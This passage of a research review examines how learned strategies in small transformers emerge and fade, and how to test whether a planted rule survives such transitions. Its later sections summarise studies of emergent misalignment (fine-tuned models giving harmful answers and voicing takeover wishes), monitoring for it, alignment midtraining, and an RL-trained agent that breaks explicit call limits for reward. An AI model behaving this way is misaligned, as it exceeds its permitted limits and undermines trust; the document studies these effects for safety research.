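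With real words, the models also came to rely less on context. Given "The happy is dog", later checkpoints increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective, because it usually is one, even though it was in a noun's position. The benefit of context shrank sooner for common words than for rare ones.

This loss is fairly narrow. Fully trained language models still learn well from examples in a prompt, and a model could fail on random vectors simply because they no longer resemble the vectors it has learned for real words. Regularization, which had preserved ICL in the character task, did not preserve structural ICL. Repeatedly resetting the vectors for individual words during training did preserve it in a small artificial language. If the resetting stopped after a while, the network used its weights for common words and the context for rare ones. A before-and-after experiment would have to exempt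 the warning symbol from the resets, or they would erase the "stop" rule along with everything else the network had learned about individual tokens.

Competition between circuits may not fully explain fading. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading across several other tasks, and Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, derive it for a model that cannot form circuits.

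### Strategy without a gain in ability

Grokking also leaves training accuracy at 100%, but accuracy on unseen sums jumps. When ICL fades, accuracy stays high even on unseen sequences, as long as they resemble the training data. If the "stop" rule failed as ICL faded, a new ability could not be the cause. If the rule held then but failed when induction heads formed, the gain in ability would become a more likely cause. However, induction heads also form much more abruptly than ICL fades, and that difference could explain the failure instead.

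The emergence of ICL is a better model of the sharp left turn than its later fading. ICL emerges quickly and works on characters the network has never seen, whereas the fading leaves the network with a less general strategy. A researcher could plant the rule before ICL emerges and measure it then, at the peak of the Flip score, and again after that score has fallen close to zero. The Flip score is a better guide than the step count for placing these measurements, because the timing varies with the starting weights.

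CIWL complicates the "stop" rule because the network ends up choosing among the labels in its context, and "stop" would not normally be one of them. The rule could then weaken because "stop" is missing from the context, even if the association with the warning symbol is intact. To check for this, the researcher could include sequences in which an unrelated character has "stop" as its label, and score them separately. A planted property that consists of following the context would have a more basic problem, because the fading of ICL is the loss of that behaviour. The Flip score would directly measure such a property.

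## Tasks whose memorizing and generalizing solutions are known exactly

The Flip score shows which strategy the network follows when the context and the weights imply different answers, but not how close the network's answers are to the best that either strategy could give. In some small tasks, researchers can calculate those best answers for every input and compare the network's output with both. They can then date a change of strategy more precisely, although the comparison does not establish what has changed inside the network.

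### In-context linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used sequences of paired inputs and targets. Each sequence has its own hidden list of coefficients, w, and every target in it follows the rule

y = w·x + noise

where w·x multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The network sees some pairs that share the same w, then a new x, and has to predict y. Each w counts as one *task*. In the main set-up, w and x have eight entries, a sequence has up to 16 pairs, and the noise has a variance (σ²) of 0.25.

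The researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution before training and reused them throughout, with fresh inputs and noise each time. The network can either memorize the M tasks and work out which one produced the context, or estimate w from the context alone, which also works for unseen tasks. Both strategies read the context, so this contrast is not quite the same as the one between ICL and IWL.

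The best memorizing predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σ_m p_m w_m, with p_m proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_m·x_j)² / 2σ²)

The sum over j covers the pairs in the context, so a task that fits those pairs well gets most of the weight. No predictor does better on average on the training tasks.

The best generalizing predictor is *ridge regression* on the context:

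ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs in the context, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with its coefficients shrunk slightly towards zero. It does not depend on the training tasks, and no predictor does better on average on new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution.

### An example with two training tasks

Suppose w is a single number and the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1. Writing s for the sum of x times y over the context, the two estimates become

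memorizing: ŵ = tanh(s/σ²)

generalizing: ŵ = s/(Σx² + σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example have x = 1 and no noise:

| True task | Examples in context | Memorizing estimate | Generalizing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in training) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 (new) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
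| 0.2 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

On the training task, the memorizing predictor is correct after one example, while ridge regression needs more. On the new task, the memorizing predictor gets worse with more examples, because they move its estimate toward 1, the closer of the two tasks it allows.

### Measuring the distance to each predictor

Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine the two comparisons into one number. With d for the distance between two sets of predictions,

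position = ½ + [d(network, ridge) − d(network, memorizing)] / [2 × d(ridge, memorizing)]

A position of 0 means the network matches ridge regression, and 1 means it matches the memorizing predictor. If a network estimated w as 0.35 in the last row of the table, its position would be 0.20.

A position near 0.5 is ambiguous, because the network could be blending the two predictors or could resemble neither. Also plotting the distance to each predictor helps distinguish these cases. On training tasks, the predictors nearly agree once the context is long, so a network's strategy is easiest to see after only a few examples.

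The "stop" rule from the earlier example needs a small change because this network outputs a number. The network could learn to output 10 whenever the input carries a warning mark, since most targets in the eight-entry task lie between −6 and 6. The researcher would score the rule separately on training tasks and new tasks, and calculate the position only on inputs without the mark.

### Ridge regression that appears and then fades

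The main network that Raventós and colleagues trained matched the memorizing predictor when the number of tasks, M, was small and ridge regression when M was large, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

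Below the threshold, a network can approach ridge regression and then move to memorizing. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, observed this in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters and no weight decay. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. With very few tasks the networks went straight to memorizing, and with 362 or more they stayed with ridge regression for all 150,000 steps. This threshold is far below the earlier one, and the two set-ups differ in depth, width, noise and training schedule, so an experimenter would have to find the threshold for each new network.

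The loss on new tasks was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. The learning rate was still rising at both points, as it did for the first 50,000 steps, so matched schedules matter here too. Each run took three to four hours on Google's TPU chips and saved 2,203 checkpoints, more than enough to measure the model before, at and after the minimum.

Carroll and colleagues also found the change without using either formula. They recorded the outputs of all their networks on the same inputs throughout training and looked for the main directions in which those outputs varied. The second-largest direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and memorizing. This method could help with tasks where nobody knows the best predictors. But random drift can produce similar turns, and they trusted theirs only because the loss on new tasks turned at the same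 time.

### Trading loss against complexity

The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, so it is no surprise that it wins in the end. It is harder to explain why a network approaches ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after n samples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

The *local learning coefficient* λ measures a solution's complexity and is roughly the number of parameters the solution effectively uses. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than memorizing but a λ 50 lower. Ridge regression is then favored until n reaches about 55,000, after which memorizing is favored because the loss term grows faster with n than the complexity term.

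Their measurements partly support this. The complexity of networks that ended up memorizing rose with the number of tasks, and passed that of the ridge-regression networks at about the point where fading began. But the memorizing networks' complexity unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. In some runs, complexity jumped around when the network was closest to ridge regression, but in others with more tasks there was no clear jump. The theory also implies that every network should eventually memorize, but those with 362 or more tasks did not. The formula also doesn't cover grokking, where the network moves to a simpler solution.

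Wurgaft and colleagues turn the same idea into numerical predictions. They treat the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, in which the log-odds of memorizing after N training steps are

γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorizing) − (complexity penalty)

They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorizing predictor stores every task, so its penalty grows with M. They fit only three numbers to the networks: α, γ, and an exponent that sets how heavily complexity counts. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on linear regression, averaged over many settings. It also predicts that the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In a simpler task, guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn, the networks mostly matched this prediction, but the last two points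 deviated.

On this account, the threshold may only be the number of tasks above which memorizing takes longer than anyone has trained. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks trained on many tasks drift slowly towards memorizing, contrary to the earlier finding that such networks only get closer to ridge regression. This hardly matters for a control run, as long as the network does not memorize before the experiment ends.

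However, the formula predicts outputs without using the weights. Two separate circuits whose answers add together could produce the same mixture as a single computation that changes gradually. An experimenter needs to distinguish these cases to learn whether a change of mechanism damages a planted property.

### Generalization as unfinished memorization

Turnbull and Simon argue that a single gradual process is enough. They study *kernel regression*, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and so cannot develop new internal representations during training (*feature learning*). They show that it learns the simple polynomial terms of the memorizing predictor before the complicated ones, and that the simple terms alone approximate ridge regression.

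The example with two tasks gives a rough idea of why, although the theory uses a different expansion. For small u, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3. The memorizing estimate therefore starts with a term proportional to s, and the ridge estimate is also roughly proportional to s when the context is long. The network predicts by multiplying the estimate by the new input, so this term multiplies three numbers, which are an x and a y from the context and the new x. The next term contains s³, so it multiplies seven numbers. It moves the estimate towards the training tasks, so a model that learns lower-degree terms first will generalize until it learns this one.

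In the full theory, the model first predicts from the average training task, then generalizes, and finally memorizes. Turnbull and Simon confirmed this order in networks with a fixed random hidden layer, where training could not build new circuits. They also showed that a few tasks can be enough for generalization. When each task had three coefficients and the four training tasks were chosen to average zero and spread equally in all directions, such a network generalized almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion samples.

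In their theory, the terms responsible for memorizing depend on how far the set of training tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution. To test this in ordinary transformers, they trained 12-layer networks on three sets of 256 tasks with the same average and spread. The first set was an ordinary random draw. In the second, they reduced the *fourth cumulant*, a measure of departure from a Gaussian shape, to 30% of its usual size, and in the third they removed it. All three networks first approached ridge regression. The network trained on the ordinary tasks memorized earliest, the one with the reduced cumulant memorized later, and the one without it generalized throughout the run.

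This gives a before-and-after experiment an unusually close control. The host and control runs can have the same architecture, training settings and number of tasks, and both learn to solve new tasks, but only the host run loses that ability. The result is less decisive about mechanism, because although it shows that transformers memorize using the statistics the theory identifies, a memorizing circuit could depend on those statistics too.

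### Separate circuits for Markov chains

The rival explanation is that memorizing and generalizing circuits compete. In the small network that Nguyen and Reddy analysed, the attention layer and the MLP learn largely independently, and their contributions add. The MLP takes longer to memorize when there are more items. If it finishes before in-context learning emerges, too little error remains to drive in-context learning, so it never appears. The time in-context learning takes to emerge is extremely sensitive to the starting weights, so near the threshold of about 10,000 items, some runs memorized and others generalized, with few in between.

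The best evidence for distinct circuits comes from Markov chains. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains, each with ten possible tokens. The network could identify which training chain it was seeing, or estimate the probabilities from the context alone. Each approach could use the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs, giving four strategies. A weighted mixture of the four matched the networks' outputs almost exactly. With 128 chains, error on new chains dropped after about 600 training steps and later rose again, so the whole cycle is quick to produce.

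Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind the four strategies. Both strategies that use pairs begin in the same way, with first-layer attention to the previous token. Their second layers do different jobs:

- To generalize, the second layer acts as a statistical induction head, with attention only on the relevant earlier positions.
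- To memorize, second-layer attention spreads over the whole sequence and averages information about every pair. The average forms a *task vector* that identifies the chain, and the second MLP uses it to recall that chain's probabilities.

To test the role of the task vector, Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain.

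The course of training depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went on to memorize without ever forming a statistical induction head. With more, the head formed abruptly, at a time that did not depend on the number of chains. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the network later shifted gradually to memorizing. Above 7,000, it should keep generalizing indefinitely, apparently because the second MLP cannot recall so many chains.

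The threshold at 94 is consistent with competition between the memorizing and generalizing circuits. Near it, seeds again split into two groups. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed learning in the generalizing circuit without changing what the network could compute, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorizing by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain.

### Which observations reveal a switch of mechanism

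All of the explanations predict that performance on new tasks will rise and then fall, so this pattern does not distinguish them, and neither does a good fit to a mixture of two predictors. The competition explanation is supported by outcomes that split across seeds and by a threshold that moves when one circuit learns more slowly, since kernel regression has no competing circuits to speed up or slow down. The most direct evidence is a change in what particular heads do. Gibson and colleagues found such a change in second-layer attention, which went from selective to diffuse.

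The two accounts need not conflict, because the kernel theory covers linear regression and the circuit tracing was done on Markov chains. But an experimenter can't assume that what holds for one task holds for the other. If the "stop" rule failed as ridge regression faded, the network might simply have been learning finer and finer terms of one function, and the failure would be weak evidence about what happens when one mechanism replaces another. Markov chains are the safer choice for studying such a replacement, but the experimenter should still check which layer changes. In the character task, ICL gave way to CIWL through a change in the first layer while the second stayed the same. With Markov chains, the second layer changes and the first stays the same, so a rule stored in the second layer would be more likely to be disrupted.

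Markov chains also allow two control runs. One uses well over 7,000 chains, so that the statistical induction head forms on the same schedule as in the host run but then persists. The other forces second-layer attention to be uniform from the start. Gibson and colleagues found that such a network can still generalize with many chains and memorize with few, provided its residual stream is about 100 dimensions wide, because a task vector can then hold all the probabilities of an unfamiliar chain. If the rule weakened in the host run but survived in a network whose behaviour changed similarly without ever using an induction head, the switch of circuits would be the likely cause of the weakening.

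### Modular arithmetic learned in context

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, combined the arithmetic of grokking with in-context learning. Their network had to calculate

z = ax + by modulo 29

from a context of up to 32 solved examples that shared the same a and b. Each choice of a and b is a task, which makes 841 tasks, and there are also 841 possible inputs (x, y). The researchers held back some tasks and some inputs, so they could test for generalization to new inputs, to new tasks, or to both at once.

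The networks solved new tasks by two methods. *Ratio matching* uses an example whose x and y can both be multiplied by the same number to give the new x and y, and multiplies its answer by that number. If the context contains (1, 2) with answer 19, the answer for (3, 6) is 3 × 19, which is 28 modulo 29. *Modular regression* combines several examples. Given (1, 0) with answer 5 and (0, 1) with answer 7, the answer for (3, 4) is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7, which is 14 modulo 29. Two-layer networks relied on ratio matching throughout. Four-layer networks used it when the context was short and shifted to modular regression as the number of examples grew.

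Some heads in the two-layer network arranged numbers in circles, as grokked networks do, but in an order where multiplying corresponds to moving around the circle. This connects the task to the best-understood example of grokking. The deeper networks, including the one that shows fading, are much harder to interpret.

Six-layer networks began to solve new tasks when trained on about 256 tasks. With that many tasks, the ability rose and then faded, but with 512 it lasted. It did not fade in networks with two or four layers. In the six-layer networks it faded despite strong weight decay, although regularization had preserved ICL in the character task.

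The four test sets are the main reason to use this setup for studying a planted property. A researcher could train the "stop" rule only on familiar tasks with familiar inputs, then test separately whether it extends to new inputs and to new tasks as the network becomes able to solve them. The 512-task run has the same depth but keeps the ability, so it could serve as a control for the fading.

The networks learned only when every batch contained each training task equally often, so warned examples would have to be spread evenly across tasks. Accuracy on the training tasks also fell as performance on new tasks improved, most of all in the two-layer network. A drop in the rule's score on training tasks could be part of this general decline, so the researcher should compare it with the drop in ordinary accuracy on the same tasks.

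## Alignment tracked through training in real language models

Two kinds of study track alignment while a language model is being trained. Some use training that teaches bad behaviour and measure how suddenly the model becomes misaligned. Others use training that improves the model's abilities and test whether its existing alignment survives. Only the studies of improving ability resemble the before-and-after experiment, but the misalignment studies help show how hard it is to date a change in alignment.

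### Abrupt changes in alignment itself

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialized dataset) to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and some of the answers expressed a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built a minimal version of it using a *rank-1 LoRA adapter*. This method freezes the model's own weights and adds to a weight matrix only the product of two trained vectors, a and b:

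ΔW = α b aᵀ

where α is a fixed scaling factor. Everything the model learns is in those vectors, so researchers can watch for a change in their direction. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on risky financial advice. At each step t, they compared the adapter's vector v with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

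turn at t = cosine similarity of (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t)

The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. It spiked near step 200, but the spike did not match any change in misalignment. The spike also didn't recur when the model was trained on safe advice and then on risky advice again. The test was rough because the spike came from a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment scores came from a larger one.

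Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in answer length had made their model look more robust than it was. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore alignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A planted property in a toy network could likewise appear to survive further training because of some superficial feature of the data.

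The choice of score can make a gradual change look abrupt. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. If typical ratings fell steadily from 60 to 20, this count would stay near zero for a while and then climb quickly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment with training loss and usually found a smooth, logarithmic relationship, with more misalignment at lower loss. Misalignment could still have changed suddenly over time, because the loss sometimes dropped quickly.

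### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a control copy fine-tuned on secure code, because any fine-tuning can reduce alignment. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. A small network that stays aligned is therefore weak evidence about large ones.

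In the runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint with no statistically significant loss of alignment. Misalignment probably began somewhat earlier than this criterion indicates, because an early loss could be too small to reach significance. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, misalignment appeared after the model had learned only about 39% of the task.

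*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) separated the change in alignment from other changes in a model's behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden change in a model's overall behaviour could therefore be mostly a change in style and persona.

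The training method also affects when misalignment appears. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it appeared in far fewer steps under *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, than under *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The model's tendency to write insecure code rose slightly earlier than its broader misalignment.

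A progress measure might give warning of such a change. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested such a measure on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, they found a direction in the model's activations that separated prompts encouraging the trait from prompts discouraging it. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the activations had moved along each direction and used this to predict the share of misaligned answers.

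In 20 of 24 runs on datasets not used for calibration, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where misalignment passed 6%. An alarm at that checkpoint gives no advance notice, so the number of early warnings may be lower than 20. Total movement alone was a poor guide to misalignment. Two runs of a Llama model moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%.

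None of these studies can show whether a model stays aligned when it becomes more capable, because the models were trained directly on the bad behaviour and learned little else from the data.

### Alignment planted before reasoning training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a language model on stories and articles about AI affects how it behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI from the training text.

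The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of scenarios, drawn from articles, and held back another set, drawn from textbooks. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
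| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good example set by aligned AI carried over to new scenarios, while the bad example did not.

All the models then went through the same *post-training*, which teaches a model to act as a helpful assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the original training worked almost as well as including them throughout.

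This is good evidence that a planted tendency can survive ordinary post-training. But Tice and colleagues did not test RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics or code, is right. Each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and they could not afford to repeat the runs with other seeds.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) studied *midtraining*, a stage added between initial training and post-training, in models that then went through RL. The researchers used a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished its initial training. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI, while a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning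 with RL on mathematics, code and other questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

The three models ended up about equally capable. Aligned documents consistently led to better behaviour than misaligned ones only on tests that closely resembled the documents:

| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scenarios used to create the documents | Aligned documents did best, then no documents, then misaligned documents |
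| Multiple-choice scenarios from a textbook | A smaller difference |
| Seven chat tests, including deception and blackmail | Aligned and misaligned documents did about equally well on five tests, and each did better on one |
| Tasks for AI agents, including impossible coding problems that tempt a model to cheat | No significant difference on average |

On the chat tests, the model did at least as well with either set of documents as with none, and substantially better on two tests, including the one for blackmail. The researchers suggest that training on any text about alignment may have made the topic more salient to the model. This fits an odd result from Tice and colleagues, in which a model trained on stories of misaligned AI was better aligned after post-training than one trained on ordinary text.

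Scores improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, so it would be misleading to say that reasoning training destroyed the models' alignment. However, the difference that the documents were supposed to create between the models mostly disappeared. The documents may never have influenced behaviour in chat or agent tasks, in which case the planted property never extended to those tasks and so could not have been lost there.

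This is probably the closest published work on language models to the basic experiment. It has a planted property, a gain in ability and measurements during that gain. But it lacks a control run in the sense used here, which would be a copy trained on the aligned documents and then on an equal amount of material that did not improve its reasoning. Every copy had the reasoning training, so it is unclear whether the gain in ability weakened the effect of the documents or whether any further training would have done so. The gain was also spread over a long stretch of training, with no abrupt transition to measure around.

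Other work suggests that the content of the documents matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where Anthropic's Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. According to the summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), documents about the model's constitution (a written account of its intended character) improved its behaviour as an agent, and the improvement could last through later RL. OpenAI's researchers used only fictional scenarios, but they suggest also trying material about a model's written guidelines.

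### A motivation the model remembers but does not follow

Baines and colleagues ran controlled tests of how easily later training can override a planted motivation. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were midtrained on documents about dispatchers who followed a fair-allocation charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motivations led to the same choice. As in the character task for in-context learning, only a special test could distinguish the two.

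When the motivations conflicted in later tests, a model with 190 million tokens of charter midtraining followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it still showed knowledge of the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

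The method of practice mattered even when the examples stayed neutral. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after RL without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Most of these results come from one seed, and the task is much simpler than real deployment.

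A planted property can therefore stop affecting behaviour while the network still has the knowledge behind it. If the "stop" rule from the earlier example failed after a host transition, the researcher would need to check whether the network had lost the association with the warning symbol or had only stopped acting on it.

The charter experiments also tested whether a property extends to new cases, by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the practice examples. Even when every example favoured the charter, the largest model followed the two missing clauses only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without charter midtraining.

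### Rewards that favour breaking a rule

Training for ability can also directly reward a model for breaking a rule. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as an agent on tasks with explicit limits, such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service. The model could always finish the task within the limits but could earn more reward by exceeding them.

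As training went on, the model did more genuine work but also broke the limits more often. It did so even on nine tasks where the original model had committed no violations in 36 attempts, although about four attempts per task could have missed a rare violation. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts at one task after 128 updates.

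Shen trained another version with a penalty for any violation:

reward = task reward − λ × (1 if the model broke a limit, otherwise 0)

For a perfect learner, obeying the limits is the best choice whenever the penalty λ is larger than the extra reward from breaking them. For example, if the best legitimate plan earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.2 is enough. Shen set λ to 1. On 32 new tasks whose requirements changed partway through, the models trained with and without the penalty both did all the required work, but the first completed 89.1% safely and the second 53.1%.

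The penalized version gained ability without the same loss of compliance, so greater ability alone does not explain the violations, and the reward is the more likely cause. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) also found that RL with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. Before concluding that a gain in ability damaged a planted property, a researcher should check whether the training that produced the gain also rewarded abandoning the property.

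### The missing experiment

Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that closely studying how induction heads form could teach general lessons about safety. A limited search found no published study that follows a planted property across grokking or the formation of induction heads. The search did not cover transient in-context learning or the online forums where alignment researchers often post early results, so such a study may exist.

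The closest match was *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025), which applied *machine unlearning* to image and language models either before or after grokking. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the whole network. After grokking, it took fewer updates and reduced the networks' other performance less. Liang and Li suggest that grokked networks store different information more separately.

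If that is right, grokking could make a planted property easier to remove without damaging anything else. But the networks that had not grokked had also trained for less time, which could explain the difference. Unlearning also removes information on purpose, so the experiment does not show whether a property planted before grokking would survive it when nobody is trying to remove that property.

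Another possible starting point is *To grok or not to grok* (2023), which studies memorization and generalization in networks trained on algorithmic data with some corrupted labels. A network can fit those labels only as exceptions to the general rule, and a planted "stop" response to certain sums would be a similar exception.

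## Choosing a transition by understanding, cost, realism and resemblance

There is no published experiment to copy, so a researcher has to choose a host transition from what other studies report about each candidate. The choice should take into account understanding, cost, realism and resemblance. Because people interpret words like "realistic" differently, the scoring rules below are meant to be concrete enough that two readers who know the same studies would give the same scores.

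### Scoring rules

*Understanding* runs from 0 to 3, and each level requires the ones below it:

- Level 1: researchers can state what the network outputs before and after the transition.
- Level 2: they have also shown which parts of the network are responsible, by altering those parts.
- Level 3: they have also put an idealized version of the computation in place of the network's own, and the network still does the task.

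*Cost* is the time that one run takes on named hardware.

*Realism* is about the network, its data and its training. A transition gets one point for each of these that holds:

- The training data is natural text.
- The network sees most of its training examples only once.
- The network has more than one layer, with both attention and MLP blocks.

*Resemblance* is about the change itself, again with one point for each that holds:

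- Afterwards, the network can handle cases that it could not handle before.
- The gain extends to symbols, combinations or tasks that were absent from training.
- Researchers have found the same change in language models trained on ordinary text.

A transition can score high on realism but low on resemblance. Attention sinks, the heads that attend to the first token whatever the text, form in real language models and would score 3 for realism. They would score only 1 for resemblance, because they give the model no obvious new ability.

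| Transition | Understanding | Cost of one run | Realism | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking (addition modulo 113) | 3 | 21 minutes on a GPU | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads in the five-token task | 3 | 7 minutes on a 2018 laptop | 0 | 3 |
| Induction heads in pretraining | 2 | About 6 hours on a GPU (70 million parameters) or 3.6 days (1 billion) | 3 | 3 |
| Fading ICL (two-layer network) | 2 | At least 2 hours 20 minutes on the same laptop | 1 | 0 |
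| Fading ridge regression | 1 | About 4 hours on an eight-core TPU | 2 | 0 |

The times for pretraining and for fading ICL are estimates, worked out below. The scores in the last two rows cover only the fading of ICL. Its earlier emergence would score 3 for resemblance, as the five-token task does.

### Reasons for the scores

Grokking reaches the top level of understanding because Nanda and colleagues could replace the network's output with a formula. They fitted a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency the network used, which explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Replacing the scores with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

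The five-token induction task is understood equally well, but from different evidence. In separate clamped runs, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced either the matching steps or the copying step with ideal versions, and each time the network learned the rest of the task.

Nobody has done this for a whole language model, where more changes at once. Pythia 1B gained its induction heads between its checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Xu found that over the same interval it also came to have at least 30 heads, out of 128, attending to the previous token and at least 30 attending to their own position. Altering the induction heads shows what they contribute to copying, but not which of the simultaneous changes would have damaged a planted property.

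Fading ICL stays at level 2 because the account of what the first layer does to each label after the switch is still a conjecture. In-context regression has exact formulas for both strategies but no traced circuit. Carroll and colleagues also found that the top two directions of variation in their networks' outputs during training accounted for only 27.5% of the total. The outputs therefore change in more ways than the formulas suggest, and the move from ridge regression to memorizing is only one part of that change. The Markov-chain task, whose circuits Gibson and colleagues traced, would score 2.

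The five-token task is no more realistic than grokking. Its standard run covers a million sequences drawn from a set of 78,400, so each appears about 13 times. The two fading tasks are more realistic because they can always supply new combinations. The regression networks also have MLP blocks, which the two-layer ICL network lacks (the original 12-layer version has them and would score 2 for realism).

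Grokking gets one point for resemblance because the model learns to solve sums it could not solve before. It doesn't get the second because every number in those sums already appeared in training, in other pairs, and the task is still addition. Researchers have found milder delays in language models, but these count as a related effect, not the same change.

The combinations in the second test must be of a kind absent from training. New pairs of numbers don't qualify, because they are the same kind of combination as the training pairs. But a language model with induction heads can repeat strings of random tokens unlike ordinary text, and the five-token network can match characters it has never seen.

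### What the runs cost

A common rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a transformer:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the network makes its prediction, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Computing how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

Suppose a researcher resumes Pythia 1B from its checkpoint at 1.1 billion tokens, plants a property, and trains to 6.3 billion. That is 5.2 billion tokens, so the run takes

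6 × 10⁹ × 5.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, a cautious figure for data-centre hardware, would need about 3.6 days. A model with 70 million parameters would need 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about six hours on the same GPU. A host run and two kinds of control, each repeated with ten seeds, would take about 108 GPU-days for the larger model and 7.6 for the smaller one.

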